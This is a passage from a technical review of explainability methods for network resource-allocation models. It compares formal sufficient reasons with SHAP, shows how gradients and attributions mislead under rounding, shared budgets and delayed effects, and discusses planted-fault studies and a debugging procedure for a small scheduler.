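A proof is more faithful to the decision than a formula's score because it covers every allowed input, while the score depends on a baseline and even the best-scoring formula comes with no such guarantee. But the allowed inputs can include some that never occur. If the amount of data waiting and the time it has been waiting always rise together, a solver may still reject a reason because of a user with a huge queue and no waiting time. The guarantee also has a small gap in practice because Kolárik and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers. Proofs that account for rounding are much harder to compute.

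Unlike proofs, scores show how much each combination contributed to the output. A sufficient reason lists the features that determine the decision, but it doesn't show whether the user passed easily or narrowly.

Symbolic XAI and solvers scale differently. In Symbolic XAI, the number of terms depends on the number of features. A 20-word sentence has more than a million sets of words, or about 6,200 with the limit of four words per set. The size of the network affects only how long each run takes, so the method works on large language models. A solver has to work through the units themselves, so the networks it is used on have hundreds of units instead of billions.

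### Explaining alerts in 5G networks

Formal explanation can take much less computation for decision trees, which already consist of explicit conditions. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) compares formal explanation with SHAP on an XGBoost model that detects attacks on mobile networks by adding up the outputs of 100 trees. The formal tool, VoTE-XAI, tries removing features one at a time and keeps those needed to guarantee the alert.

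They used three datasets. 5G-NIDD contains traffic floods and scans for open ports, MSA contains attacks on the signalling between phones and the network, and PFCP contains attacks on a protocol in the network's core. They measured explanation size on 268 correct alerts and average time on 3,600.

| Dataset | Features in data | Features per alert, SHAP | Features per alert, VoTE-XAI | Time, SHAP | Time, VoTE-XAI |
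|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5G-NIDD | 92 | 20–25 | 6–15 | 0.032 s | 0.002 s |
| MSA | 478 | 59–90 | 27–41 | 0.034 s | 0.0017 s |
| PFCP | 83 | 16–20 | 4–6 | 0.03 s | 0.001 s |

VoTE-XAI was faster and gave shorter explanations on all three datasets. Its explanations were shorter partly because Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani counted every feature with a positive SHAP value, however small. An analyst could shorten the SHAP list by ignoring the smallest values, but would have to choose a cut-off and would have no guarantee that the remaining features were enough to produce the alert.

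These times are for finding one minimal reason per alert. Finding all minimal reasons took up to 9 seconds per alert for 5G-NIDD and up to 1.8 seconds for PFCP. For MSA, it took about 17 hours on average for a single type of attack. That might be acceptable when investigating an attack afterwards, but not while the attack is happening.

The two methods often identified different features as important. In one type of port scan, a feature that limits how far reply packets can travel appeared in 97% of the minimal reasons, but its average SHAP value was zero. All of SHAP's top features also appeared in VoTE-XAI's reasons. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani conclude that SHAP misses features that are important for security, some of which, they note, are known signs of attack.

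The disagreement does not necessarily mean that SHAP is wrong. Suppose every user in a scheduler's log has a good channel, and the scheduler follows AND. With these users as the baseline, SHAP gives the channel a score of 0 because all of them have the same channel quality. A sufficient reason still includes the channel because a poor channel would change the decision. Both results are correct, since SHAP compares a user with the baseline, while a sufficient reason also accounts for values that the baseline lacks. An analyst who wants to know what sets an attack apart from ordinary traffic might prefer SHAP, while one who wants to know what would stop the alert needs the logic.

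Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani also found that, for attacks of the same type, the features in VoTE-XAI's explanations were more consistent than those in SHAP's. This result is harder to interpret because they measured consistency differently for each method. They used how much the values varied for SHAP and how often a feature appeared for VoTE-XAI. A feature's SHAP value could vary a lot even if the feature always ranked near the top.

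They also examined all 37 false alarms in 5G-NIDD. The explanations mostly contained features such as traffic volume and packet size. Unlike the explanations of real attacks, they lacked features describing the packets' route or the opening exchange of a connection. Analysts might use this difference to deprioritize likely false alarms, but 37 cases are too few to show how reliable it is.

### When the formula is too long to read

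An exact formula can be too long for a person to use. The formulas from Kolárik and colleagues can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes each, compared with a few kilobytes for those from VeriX. Even the much shorter explanations for MSA alerts contain 27 to 41 conditions. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026) reviews 273 studies of symbolic explanation for deep networks and finds the same trade-off in rules extracted from networks, because short sets of rules miss unusual cases and long ones become unreadable. It cites the classic estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory.

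This is a serious objection to giving people a complete formula, but a narrower question often has a short answer. For example, a rule that requires at least five of ten conditions has 252 parts if it is written with only AND and OR, as a list of every combination of five. But explaining why any one user passes takes only five conditions, and the whole rule is short in a language that allows counting. Inflated explanations also cover more cases without adding conditions.

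People can use a long formula without reading it. Kolárik and colleagues had a computer search each formula for the darkest version of a handwritten digit that was still guaranteed to keep its label. This took a few seconds and produced a picture showing how far each pixel could change. An operator could also ask whether a formula for refusing a block covers any user with an emergency call. The answer would be yes, with an example, or no, and it would be as reliable as the formula. A plain-language summary would be easier to read, but it would lose the guarantee unless someone checked it against the model again.

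Researchers mostly don't know whether these explanations help people. Stan and colleagues report that studies with human participants are scarce and that methods are hard to compare because researchers evaluate them in so many different ways. They also describe experiments with 3,800 participants in which people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. An exact explanation could have the same effect. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani have not yet tested their explanations on security analysts, so it is unclear whether analysts handle an alert any better when they see six features instead of twenty.

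## Reading raw explanations of an allocation model

The four scorers decide about one user at a time, so giving that user a block takes nothing from anyone else. A real allocation model has to divide a limited supply among users, and each decision changes the queues and traffic it handles next. Both facts make its gradients and attributions harder to interpret, even when they are exactly right.

### A typical allocator

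Rezazadeh, Barrachina-Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Explainable Reasoning in 6G*, describe TANGO, an agent that learns by reinforcement how many resource blocks to assign in one cell of a 5G test network. It is small enough to describe in full:

- *State:* the signal-to-noise ratio, the volume of traffic, the capacity left over, and the allocation gap, which is the difference between the resources allocated and those needed.
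- *Action:* a number of resource blocks, up to 52, in steps of 2 or 5.
- *Reward:* a base amount that depends on demand and on the traffic served, plus a bonus if the two nearly match. If the mismatch exceeds a set limit in either direction, the agent gets a penalty instead.

The agent's policy gives each action a probability. Training favours actions that lead to a high *return*, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the present reward and r₁ is the next one. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less.

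Other models divide capacity among several users or classes of service. *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing* (Fatehi, Rahmani Ghourtani and colleagues, 2026) presents one for three network slices. Its state includes each slice's queue, load, signal quality and predicted demand, and its actions set each slice's power, resource blocks and computing capacity.

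### Which number to differentiate

A gradient needs an output that can change by a small amount, but resource blocks come in whole numbers. Suppose a model gives three users scores of 2, 1 and 0, and divides 52 blocks among them using softmax. This function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. The model rounds each user's share of the blocks down to a whole number, then gives one of the two remaining blocks to each of the two users with the largest remainders.

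| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Share | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Share of 52 blocks | 34.59 | 12.73 | 4.68 |
| Blocks received | 34 | 13 | 5 |

Raising user 1's score by 0.005 doesn't change the allocation. Raising it by 0.007 moves a block from user 3 to user 1, and raising it by 0.01 takes the block from user 2 instead. The derivative of each user's number of blocks with respect to this score is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. To get a useful gradient, an engineer has to differentiate something the model computes earlier, such as the share before rounding.

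For an agent that picks one action from a list, the engineer could use the chosen action's score before softmax. The probability after softmax is less useful because it saturates. With two actions, if one action's score leads by 6 points, its probability is 0.998, and the derivatives are about a hundred times smaller than at a tie.

Some agents, such as deep Q-networks, instead estimate each action's *value*, the return expected from taking it. Derivatives of the value reflect the action's estimated later effects, but also anything that makes the situation better or worse whichever action the agent takes.

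For example, suppose an agent decides whether to give a user 5 or 10 blocks. It considers the cell's load and the user's queue, both between 0 and 1, and estimates these values:

- 10 blocks: 6 − 5·load + 3·queue
- 5 blocks: 7 − 5·load + queue

| Number to differentiate | Derivative for load | Derivative for queue |
|---|---|---|
| Value of 10 blocks | −5 | 3 |
| Value of 5 blocks | −5 | 1 |
| Difference between the two | 0 | 2 |

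The value of giving 10 blocks minus the value of the other action is 2·queue − 1, so the agent gives 10 blocks whenever the queue is above 0.5. Load lowers both values by the same amount and has no effect on the choice, but an engineer who looked only at the value of giving 10 blocks would think that load mattered most.

The difference between two actions is therefore usually the best number for explaining a choice. It requires an alternative action to compare against, just as an attribution requires a baseline, and "why 10 blocks and not 5?" can have a different answer from "why 10 and not none?" The display in Guo's example marks two users' rewards as influential, but an engineer who doesn't know which two actions to compare can't tell whether those rewards favoured keeping a user or moving that user to Wi-Fi.

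Xiao and colleagues describe a related method that splits the reward into parts, learns a value for each part, and compares two actions part by part. Suppose giving blocks to video instead of phone calls changes the estimated return by +3 for throughput, −1 for delay and −1 for energy. The throughput gain alone outweighs both losses, so it is enough to explain the choice. This explanation describes expected results, so the engineer still needs gradients or attributions to identify which inputs led to the estimates.

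### A fixed budget couples the users

When users share a fixed total, one user's allocation depends on everyone else's data. For softmax, the derivative of user 1's share with respect to user 1's own score is s₁(1 − s₁), where s₁ is that share. With respect to user 2's score, it is −s₁s₂. In the example, the derivatives of user 1's share are:

| Score of user 1 | Score of user 2 | Score of user 3 |
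|---|---|---|
| 0.223 | −0.163 | −0.060 |

The three numbers add up to zero because raising all three scores by the same amount leaves the shares unchanged. They also describe how the three users' shares change when user 1's score rises. User 1 gains 0.223 per point, mostly from user 2, whose share is larger than user 3's.

An engineer could easily misread the negative derivatives as evidence that the model has learned a relationship between users. Suppose the model scores each user only from that user's own data, and each extra unit in a queue adds 0.5 to that user's score. The derivative of user 1's share with respect to user 2's queue is then −0.081, entirely because of the budget. The engineer can check this by differentiating user 1's score before softmax with respect to user 2's queue, which gives zero.

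The budget also creates interactions that the scoring rule lacks. User 1's share rises by 0.216 if only user 2 leaves and by 0.066 if only user 3 leaves. If both leave, it rises by 0.335, more than the sum of the separate increases.

In a realistic example from Fatehi and colleagues, delay suddenly rose in a slice for urgent traffic, where the target is under 1 millisecond. Their system responded by reallocating blocks and power.

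| | Urgent traffic | Mobile broadband | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of blocks, before → after | 30% → 55% | 50% → 30% | 15% → 15% |
| Share of power, before → after | 25% → 42% | 45% → 30% | 20% → 18% |
| Delay (ms), before → after | 1.15 → 0.98 | 12 → 18 | 95 → 97 |

The urgent slice gained 25 percentage points of the blocks, 20 from broadband and 5 that no slice had been using. Broadband's delay rose by half. The system displayed a score of 0.89 for the urgent slice's overflowing buffer and 0.76 for interference from broadband. These scores are consistent with a rule that requires both conditions and with one that requires only the overflow. They also don't show whether the system would have made the same change if broadband had had fewer blocks to give up.

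### Signal and interference

Features can interact even for a single user with no budget to share. A standard formula gives the data rate per unit of bandwidth as

log₂(1 + S/(1 + I)),

where S is the strength of the signal and I is the strength of the interference, both measured relative to background noise. At S = 3 and I = 2, the rate is log₂(2) = 1. The derivative for signal is 1/(ln 2 · (1 + I + S)) = 0.240, and the derivative for interference is −0.240.

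An engineer could reasonably conclude that a little more signal would exactly make up for a little more interference. That is correct at this point, but the two derivatives don't show that the value of signal depends on interference:

| Interference | Rate at S = 3 | Derivative for signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.361 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.160 |

The additive function 0.240·S − 0.240·I + 0.760 has the same rate and derivatives as the model at S = 3 and I = 2. At this level of interference, it would give a user with no signal a rate of 0.279, although the true rate is zero. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero signal and zero interference attributes 1.55 to the signal and −0.55 to the interference. These attributions add up to the rate of 1 but also don't show that the signal's effect depends on the interference. The pairwise difference shows this dependence. Raising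 the signal from 0 to 3 adds 2 to the rate without interference but only 1 when I = 2, so the difference is −1.

The derivatives also depend on the units. Engineers often measure signal and interference in decibels, a logarithmic scale. For this user, the derivatives per decibel are 0.166 for signal and −0.111 for interference. Signal now looks 1.5 times as important as interference, although neither the user nor the formula has changed.

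In the model by Fatehi and colleagues, a slice's power is also spread over its blocks, so more blocks mean less power for each. Suppose a slice has 2 blocks and a signal-to-noise ratio of 3, for a total rate of 2·log₂(4) = 4. Doubling only the blocks raises the rate to 5.29, and doubling only the power raises it to 5.61. Doubling both raises it to 8, which is 1.10 more than adding the two separate gains would give. An agent that sets both therefore has a reason to increase them together, which separate scores for blocks and power would not show.

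### Effects that arrive later

A score for one decision leaves out what happens next. Suppose a scheduler gives a user one-fifth as many blocks as there are units of data in the queue, ignoring rounding, and each block carries one unit. If the queue has one extra unit, the user gets 0.2 extra blocks now. This leaves 0.8 extra units for the next step, which lead to another 0.16 blocks, and so on:

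| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra data at start | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.512 | |
| Extra blocks | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.128 | 0.102 | 1 |

The gradient at the first step is 0.2, but the extra data eventually leads to one extra block. A scheduler that clears the queue immediately has a gradient of 1 and also gives one extra block in total. The difference between the two schedulers is how quickly they respond, but someone comparing the gradients would think that queue length affected the second scheduler's allocation five times as much. With a fixed budget, the extra blocks come from other users, whose queues then grow.

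Some inputs result from earlier decisions. TANGO's allocation gap depends on how many blocks the agent gave last time, and the rewards in Guo's example follow from earlier actions. If such an input has a high score, the engineer has to ask why it has that value.

Software usually can't trace the effect further by differentiating, because it has no formula for how phones and their users will behave. With a simulator, an engineer can run the same traffic twice, making one small change at the start of the second run, and compare the totals. An action's estimated value includes later effects without extra runs, but it combines them into one number, which may be wrong and doesn't show when they occur.

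Xiao and colleagues recommend a method called Reward Processing for schedulers with memory. It separates rewards by type of event, such as successful transmissions and collisions, then traces each type back through the network's memory to earlier observations. This could show which past observation influenced a choice, though one would still need to test whether changing that observation changes the choice.

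### Integrated Gradients in network slicing

In *Towards Bridging the FL Performance-Explainability Trade-Off*, Roy, Chergui and Verikoukis (2023) were early to use attributions while training an allocation model. They used federated learning, in which each site trains on its own data and sends only the model's weights to a central server, which averages them. They simulated three slices, for video, social media and web browsing, with 100 local control loops and 1,000 samples in each local dataset. The model predicted how much processor capacity a slice would use from app traffic, channel quality and the use of multiple antennas.

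During training, software repeatedly calculated what they call the model's confidence:

1. Compute Integrated Gradients for each sample and divide each attribution by the feature's value. With a baseline of zero, this gives the average derivative along the line.
2. Apply softmax to the sizes of these numbers to give each feature a probability.
3. Set each feature to zero with that probability.
4. Count how many of the samples predicted to be within the agreed range of processor use are still within it.

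Training required this confidence to be at least 82% to 85%, depending on the slice. Roy and colleagues report that it stayed above 85% with this requirement and fell during training without it. The model took 16.67% less computation time to settle, and the sites exchanged about 17,000 kilobytes of data instead of 78,000. The paper gives different numbers of training rounds in its text and its table.

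These are useful savings, but high confidence is not evidence that the attributions were faithful, although Roy and colleagues suggest it is. Confidence is also high when the attributions point to features that don't matter, because setting those to zero doesn't change the prediction. A model that always made the same prediction would have perfect confidence. We therefore learn little from the fact that SHAP and gradient times input led to almost the same confidence as Integrated Gradients.

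For the user with a long queue and a good channel, the AND and OR scorers have identical attributions, so each feature has a 1/2 probability of becoming zero. Under OR, the user keeps the block unless both features become zero, so the confidence is 3/4. Under AND, the user keeps it only if neither does, so the confidence is 1/4. Confidence differs between the two rules because computing it involves running the model on changed inputs. But requiring high confidence would push training away from AND, which may be the right rule.

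The paper's formula also counts a prediction if it is above the lower limit *or* below the upper one, which is true of every number. The reported confidence varies, so the software presumably required both conditions.

After training, Roy and colleagues used SHAP to examine the video slice and found that channel quality had the most influence on predicted processor use. Its SHAP values were mostly positive. They interpret this as a sign that better channels reduce processor use, because fewer packets need to be resent. Earlier in the paper, however, they expect the opposite, because a better channel delivers more packets to process. A positive SHAP value shows that channel quality raised the prediction, but not whether the quality was high or low. Both explanations sound plausible to an engineer, and deciding between them requires varying channel quality and running the model.

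### A self-explaining agent

Another approach builds scores into the policy. In *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025) trained agents in a simulation with three phones and three base stations. Each phone runs a copy of the agent, which chooses a station to connect to or disconnect from. The agent has 13 inputs, including the phone's connections and each station's signal and load. The reward measures the quality of the user's experience.

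For each action, the agent computes a score

f(x) = θ₁(x)·x₁ + … + θ₁₃(x)·x₁₃,

where a neural network sets the weights θ anew for each input. The explanation consists of these weights and the products θᵢxᵢ. One version also adds a constant for each action. Nowosadko and colleagues compared the agents with an ordinary network and with Dynamic Selection, the best hand-written rule in use, over 15 runs of 1,200 steps.

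| Policy | Mean return | Median return |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining | 1.805 | 1.807 |
| Self-explaining, with constant | 1.780 | 1.799 |
| Ordinary network | 1.803 | 1.890 |
| Dynamic Selection | 1.428 | 1.456 |

The built-in explanations reduce performance little, if at all, here. The differences among the three learned policies are small compared with the spread of about 0.2 in each result.

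The score looks like a weighted sum, but any relation between the inputs is now inside the weights. For example, the product qc, which matches AND, equals θ₁q + θ₂c when (θ₁, θ₂) is (c, 0), (0, q) or (c/2, q/2). For the user who meets both conditions, the values of θ₁q and θ₂c are (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1/2, 1/2), although the function is the same. Nowosadko and colleagues acknowledge that the network setting the weights remains opaque.

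The agent's actions make such relations likely. A single action toggles the connection between a phone and a station. A sensible agent should take this action if the phone is disconnected and the signal is good, or if the phone is connected and the signal is poor. This is XOR, so a good signal should count for the action in the first case and against it in the second. Averaging over both cases could make signal look unimportant.

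To avoid this kind of cancellation, Nowosadko and colleagues group similar decisions before averaging. They use a "sway score", which is a feature's product θᵢxᵢ for the chosen action minus its largest product for any other action. For one station, they found two groups. In the first, the number of phones at the station and the signal from a rival station counted against the action. In the second, more surprising group, only the signal from a different station and the connection to it mattered much. They suspect this group is not a natural one. Penalising weights that change quickly with the input made the groups clearer, but a stronger penalty also lowered the return.

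The sway score also has a weakness, because the best alternative can differ from feature to feature. Suppose two features contribute 3 and 3 to the chosen action, 5 and 0 to a second action, and 0 and 5 to a third. The chosen action wins with 6 points against 5 and 5, but both features have a sway score of 3 − 5 = −2, so both appear to count against the winning action. Comparing the chosen action with one named alternative avoids this problem.

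As a check, Nowosadko and colleagues compared average sway scores with other attributions. The sway scores correlated strongly with DeepLIFT and gradient times input, but weakly at best with GradientSHAP, which averages gradients between the input and several baselines. The agreement with gradient times input follows partly from the design. By the product rule, the derivative of the score with respect to feature i is θᵢ plus terms that depend on how quickly the weights change. Training keeps those changes small, so the derivative is close to θᵢ, and gradient times input is close to θᵢxᵢ. So although the correlation is good evidence that the penalty worked, it is only weak evidence that the scores reflect the agent's reasons. Nowosadko and colleagues also note that their explanations cover one step at a time and may miss long-term strategy.

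### TANGO's importance scores and hand-written rules

TANGO uses importance scores to change the reward. It arranges its four inputs in a graph with four nodes, each holding two inputs, and connects every node to the others. A second model, the explainer, learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for each input and connection, along with the score's uncertainty. These scores come from learned masks instead of gradients, but they are still raw explanations.

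At regular intervals, the software applies two rules that Rezazadeh and colleagues wrote by hand:

- If a node's importance is above 0.8, its uncertainty is below 0.2, and its inputs are similar to those of a connected node, raise the reward.
- If a node is important but not similar to its neighbours, lower the reward.

With these rules, TANGO reached 96.39% accuracy, 1.22 times that of the same agent without the explainer and rules. An allocation counted as accurate if it was within 2 megabits per second of what the traffic needed.

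That is a substantial improvement, but it doesn't show that the importance scores were right. The comparison removed the explainer and both rules together, so any well-timed change to the reward might have helped. Running the rules on randomly shuffled importance scores would be a better test. The rules also describe the explanation and not the allocation, so an engineer who knew both rules would still not know when the agent gives 20 blocks instead of 10.

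The scores themselves are hard to interpret. Some inputs appear in more than one node, and their importance differs between appearances:

| Input | Importance at each appearance |
|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1.00, 0.20 |
| Traffic volume | 1.00, 0.80, 0.00 |
| Leftover capacity | 1.00 |
| Allocation gap | 0.48, 1.00 |

According to the paper's list of inputs, the last two scores for traffic volume belong to identical copies in the same node. One copy may have been enough to reproduce the output, so that the explainer could ignore the other. But an operator who asked how much the agent relies on traffic volume would get three scores.

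Rezazadeh and colleagues also compare the connections' scores early in training with later ones. They take one connection's fall from 1 to 0 as a sign that the agent had at first relied on it too much. However, the early scores are too uncertain to support this conclusion, because every connection had an uncertainty of at least 0.63 at that stage, far above the limit of 0.2 in their own rule.

### Radio quantities and time limits

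Xiao and colleagues argue that explanations for radio control should refer to quantities engineers use, remain stable as channels and users change, and take little enough computation for real-time control. They recommend reporting the extra running time, energy and signalling under real operating conditions. Explanations of allocation models can often refer to familiar quantities easily, because the models' inputs already have names such as queue length and channel quality. A score for one of TANGO's nodes is harder to relate to a single quantity, since a node can combine signal quality with the allocation gap.

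Time is a bigger constraint. An exact Shapley calculation for an agent with 13 inputs needs 2¹³ = 8,192 model runs. At a tenth of a millisecond per run, this would take 0.8 seconds, while a gradient would take well under a millisecond. Fatehi and colleagues consider SHAP queries after each decision incompatible with a 10-millisecond limit. Their system displays the attention weights it already computed for the decision, so the explanation adds no time. For the urgent slice, the decision took 18 milliseconds, within the 25-millisecond limit for that level of control.

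This limit matters only if the explanation is part of the control loop, as in TANGO. An engineer investigating yesterday's fault can spend minutes on one decision if the operator saved the inputs and the model version that made it.

Speed also doesn't make attention weights faithful. To encourage faithfulness, Fatehi and colleagues train the weights to correlate with the size of the gradient of total utility, a score for how well all three slices are doing. This gradient shows which inputs affect the network's performance, but the policy may not use those inputs. Using only the gradient's size also discards its sign, as in a saliency map.

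The utility can also saturate, because its service-quality part stays at its maximum as long as every slice meets its targets. That part's gradient is then zero, even if a slice is about to miss a target. Fatehi and colleagues report that their system resolved the urgent slice's problem in 0.8 minutes, compared with an average of 11.5 minutes for manual troubleshooting. That would be much faster, but one incident can't show how often the displayed causes are correct.

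## Finding faults in an allocation model

It is hard to judge whether an explanation has found a model's fault when nobody knows what the fault is, so researchers plant a fault in a model and check whether the explanations reveal it.

### Planted faults

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and tested 15 attribution methods on them. For one fault, they put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell the two backgrounds apart 97% of the time with no animal in the picture, so it had learned the misleading cue.

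The attribution maps did highlight the background. Their structural similarity to the same method's map of the empty background was between 0.78 and 0.98, where 1 means identical. Using each method's own map made this comparison lenient. With a stricter reference that weighted the whole background equally, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1.

The methods did much worse at finding mislabelled training examples. Adebayo and colleagues swapped the labels of 10% of the training images, then compared the map for each of these images with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so it was hard to tell from the maps which labels were wrong.

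Another test fed pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The gradient maps looked much like those from a network trained on clothing, with a similarity of 0.70, but the rank correlation between the pixel scores was only 0.001. An engineer comparing two models should therefore compare the pixel scores as well as how the maps look.

Finally, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a classifier of dog breeds. They saw its predictions and maps, then rated whether they would recommend selling it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are their median ratings:

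| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Mislabelled training data | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The maps barely reflect mislabelled training data, but people rejected the classifier with that fault most firmly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. When the fault was a misleading background, most people noticed that the maps highlighted an unexpected area, but some still recommended the classifier.

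### Faults that nobody suspects

In those tests, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people who don't know the cue, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

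The table shows results for the hospital tag in X-rays used to estimate the age of bones. All the numbers are structural similarities.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
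| Both networks' maps of an untagged image, with each other | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Both networks' maps highlighted the tag, though the normal network's did so less. But when the task was to identify dog breeds, the normal network's gradient maps matched the tag slightly better than the faulty network's (0.76 compared with 0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it.

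No map can highlight the tag on untagged images. Most methods gave noticeably different maps for the two networks, but an engineer rarely has a normal copy for comparison, and a difference between maps doesn't identify its cause. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from faulty and normal models, and reaches a more optimistic conclusion about whether some methods can detect unknown cues. Blur was harder to expose with attribution methods, even when the researchers knew about it, because it has no distinct shape to highlight.

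Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would deploy a classifier. Among people not warned about misleading cues, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 4 out of 5 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad. A warning did not change the SmoothGrad rating. People rejected the faulty classifier, with a median of 2, only if they were warned and used TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names. The researchers advise engineers who suspect a visible cue to compute attributions for the output it favours, using inputs that contain the cue.

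Ordinary performance tests can make such a fault look like an improvement. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) added coughs only to recordings of happy speech. The network's score for recognising happiness rose from 0.761 to 0.943, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace predictions to regions of particular training images. They report that this reveals shortcuts, based on small patches, that conventional attributions miss.

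Some faults are easier to find in allocation models than in image models because the inputs are usually named columns. If "user identifier" has its own score, an engineer doesn't have to recognise a strange patch in a picture. But a wrong relation between two legitimate columns is harder to spot, like blur in an image, because no column represents it.

### Are scores useful for debugging?

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020), in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*, regard saliency maps as superficial "hints" rather than explanations, though they still consider the maps useful to developers. A map showing which part of a scene led to a misclassification may not help an ordinary user, but it may give a researcher an idea for fixing the model.

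In *Position*, a paper calling for better foundations in explainability research, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) complain that explanations "rarely influence real-world workflows" and that people often discard them without acting on them. In their own survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, however, 44% said explanations had helped significantly, and another 32% said they had helped moderately. About 53% had used explanations for debugging, and 71% had used feature attributions.

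The sample was small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who liked explanations may have been more willing to take part. 44% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Some of the reported help may therefore have come from explanations that were wrong.

The complaint is mostly about using explanations after someone has produced them, and 38% of respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their work. A hint is useful to a developer who can test it. With an allocation model, the developer can do this by running the model on chosen inputs, which usually takes little time.

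### Three faults in the small scheduler

Suppose the small scheduler gives a block whenever the score is above 0, and an operator wants it to follow AND. Three faults show what Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of zeros, can and cannot reveal.

**A leaked identifier.** In the training examples, one test phone always got a block, and the data included an identifier feature u that is 1 for this phone and 0 for every other phone. The scheduler learned the score ReLU(q + c + 2u − 1). When the test phone has a short queue and a poor channel, its score is 1, and Integrated Gradients attributes all of it to u. An engineer who sees this will suspect the identifier.

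For every other user, u and its attribution are 0, so the engineer has to examine the test phone to find the fault, just as researchers had to examine images that contained the hospital tag. A high attribution also doesn't prove that the identifier decided the outcome. If the test phone has a long queue and a good channel, the score is 3, with 1.5 attributed to u and 0.75 to each of the other features. Without u, the score would still be 1, and the phone would still get its block.

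The scheduler can learn **OR instead of AND** if every user in the training examples met both conditions or neither, because both rules then fit the examples equally well. The attributions for the user at (1, 1) are the same under both rules, so they don't reveal the fault. The engineer can expose it by running the scheduler on a user with a long queue and a poor channel, (1, 0), for which AND gives 0 and OR gives 1. This single run is enough and requires no attributions, but the engineer has to know which rule the operator wanted.

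Suppose the score is qc, which matches AND, and the channel reading gets stuck at 0. A user with a long queue and a good channel is then recorded as (q, c) = (1, 0) and gets no block. The channel's value equals its baseline, so its attribution is 0. But the derivative with respect to c is q, which is 1 for this user, so correcting the reading would raise the score from 0 to its maximum.

A different baseline may not help. If the channel quality reading is stuck at 0.7 and the baseline is the average over recent users, the baseline is also 0.7, so the attribution is still 0. An engineer who removes features with low average attributions might then delete channel quality from the model, which would make the fault permanent.

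A large gradient with a zero attribution can come from a stuck reading or from a user who really has a poor channel. The simplest way to tell which is to check whether the reading ever changes from user to user.

The gradient can also be meaningless if the reading was stuck at 0 throughout training. Training changes an input's weights in proportion to its value, so the weights on this reading keep their random starting values unless the training method also shrinks unused weights. With random weights, the scheduler might respond unpredictably when a technician fixes the sensor, so the engineer would also need to retrain it on readings from the working sensor.

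### A procedure for debugging

These examples suggest using scores to decide what to test, and outputs to decide what is wrong:

1. *Choose suspects.* Compute scores for decisions that caused complaints and for a sample of ordinary ones. List features that score high but shouldn't matter. Add every feature in the intended rule, even if its score is 0, and check that its readings vary.
2. *Vary the suspects together.* Keep the other features at their recorded values, and run the model on every combination of the suspects. Compare the final allocations, since rounding and a shared budget can change what the scores suggest.
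3. *Check the relation on many states.* Turn the intended rule into a test, such as "no block without both a long queue and a good channel", and apply it to recorded and constructed states. Discard constructed states that could never occur.
4. *Repair and retest.* Remove the identifier, add training examples of users who meet only one condition, or fix the sensor. After retraining, run all the tests again.

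The scheduler with the leaked identifier shows why we should test the suspect inputs in combination. Suppose the test phone has a long queue and a good channel. Switching off the identifier u doesn't change the decision, so the identifier looks harmless. Emptying the queue also leaves the block in place, which violates the intended rule but doesn't show why. Doing both removes the block, so the identifier kept it in place when only the queue was empty. Three suspect inputs have eight combinations, and the scheduler wrongly gives a block in three of them, all with u = 1.

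Scores save a lot of work at this stage by shortening the list of features to test. Testing every combination of three binary features in 1,000 recorded states takes 8,000 runs, and each extra feature doubles that number. The scores may leave out a feature that matters, so the list should also include features from the intended rule.

Finding rare faults requires testing more states. If a fault affects one state in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 states has a 37% chance of missing it. Retesting after retraining matters because the fault can return in another form. For example, if the test phone always stayed in one laboratory, a retrained scheduler might use the phone's location instead of its identifier.

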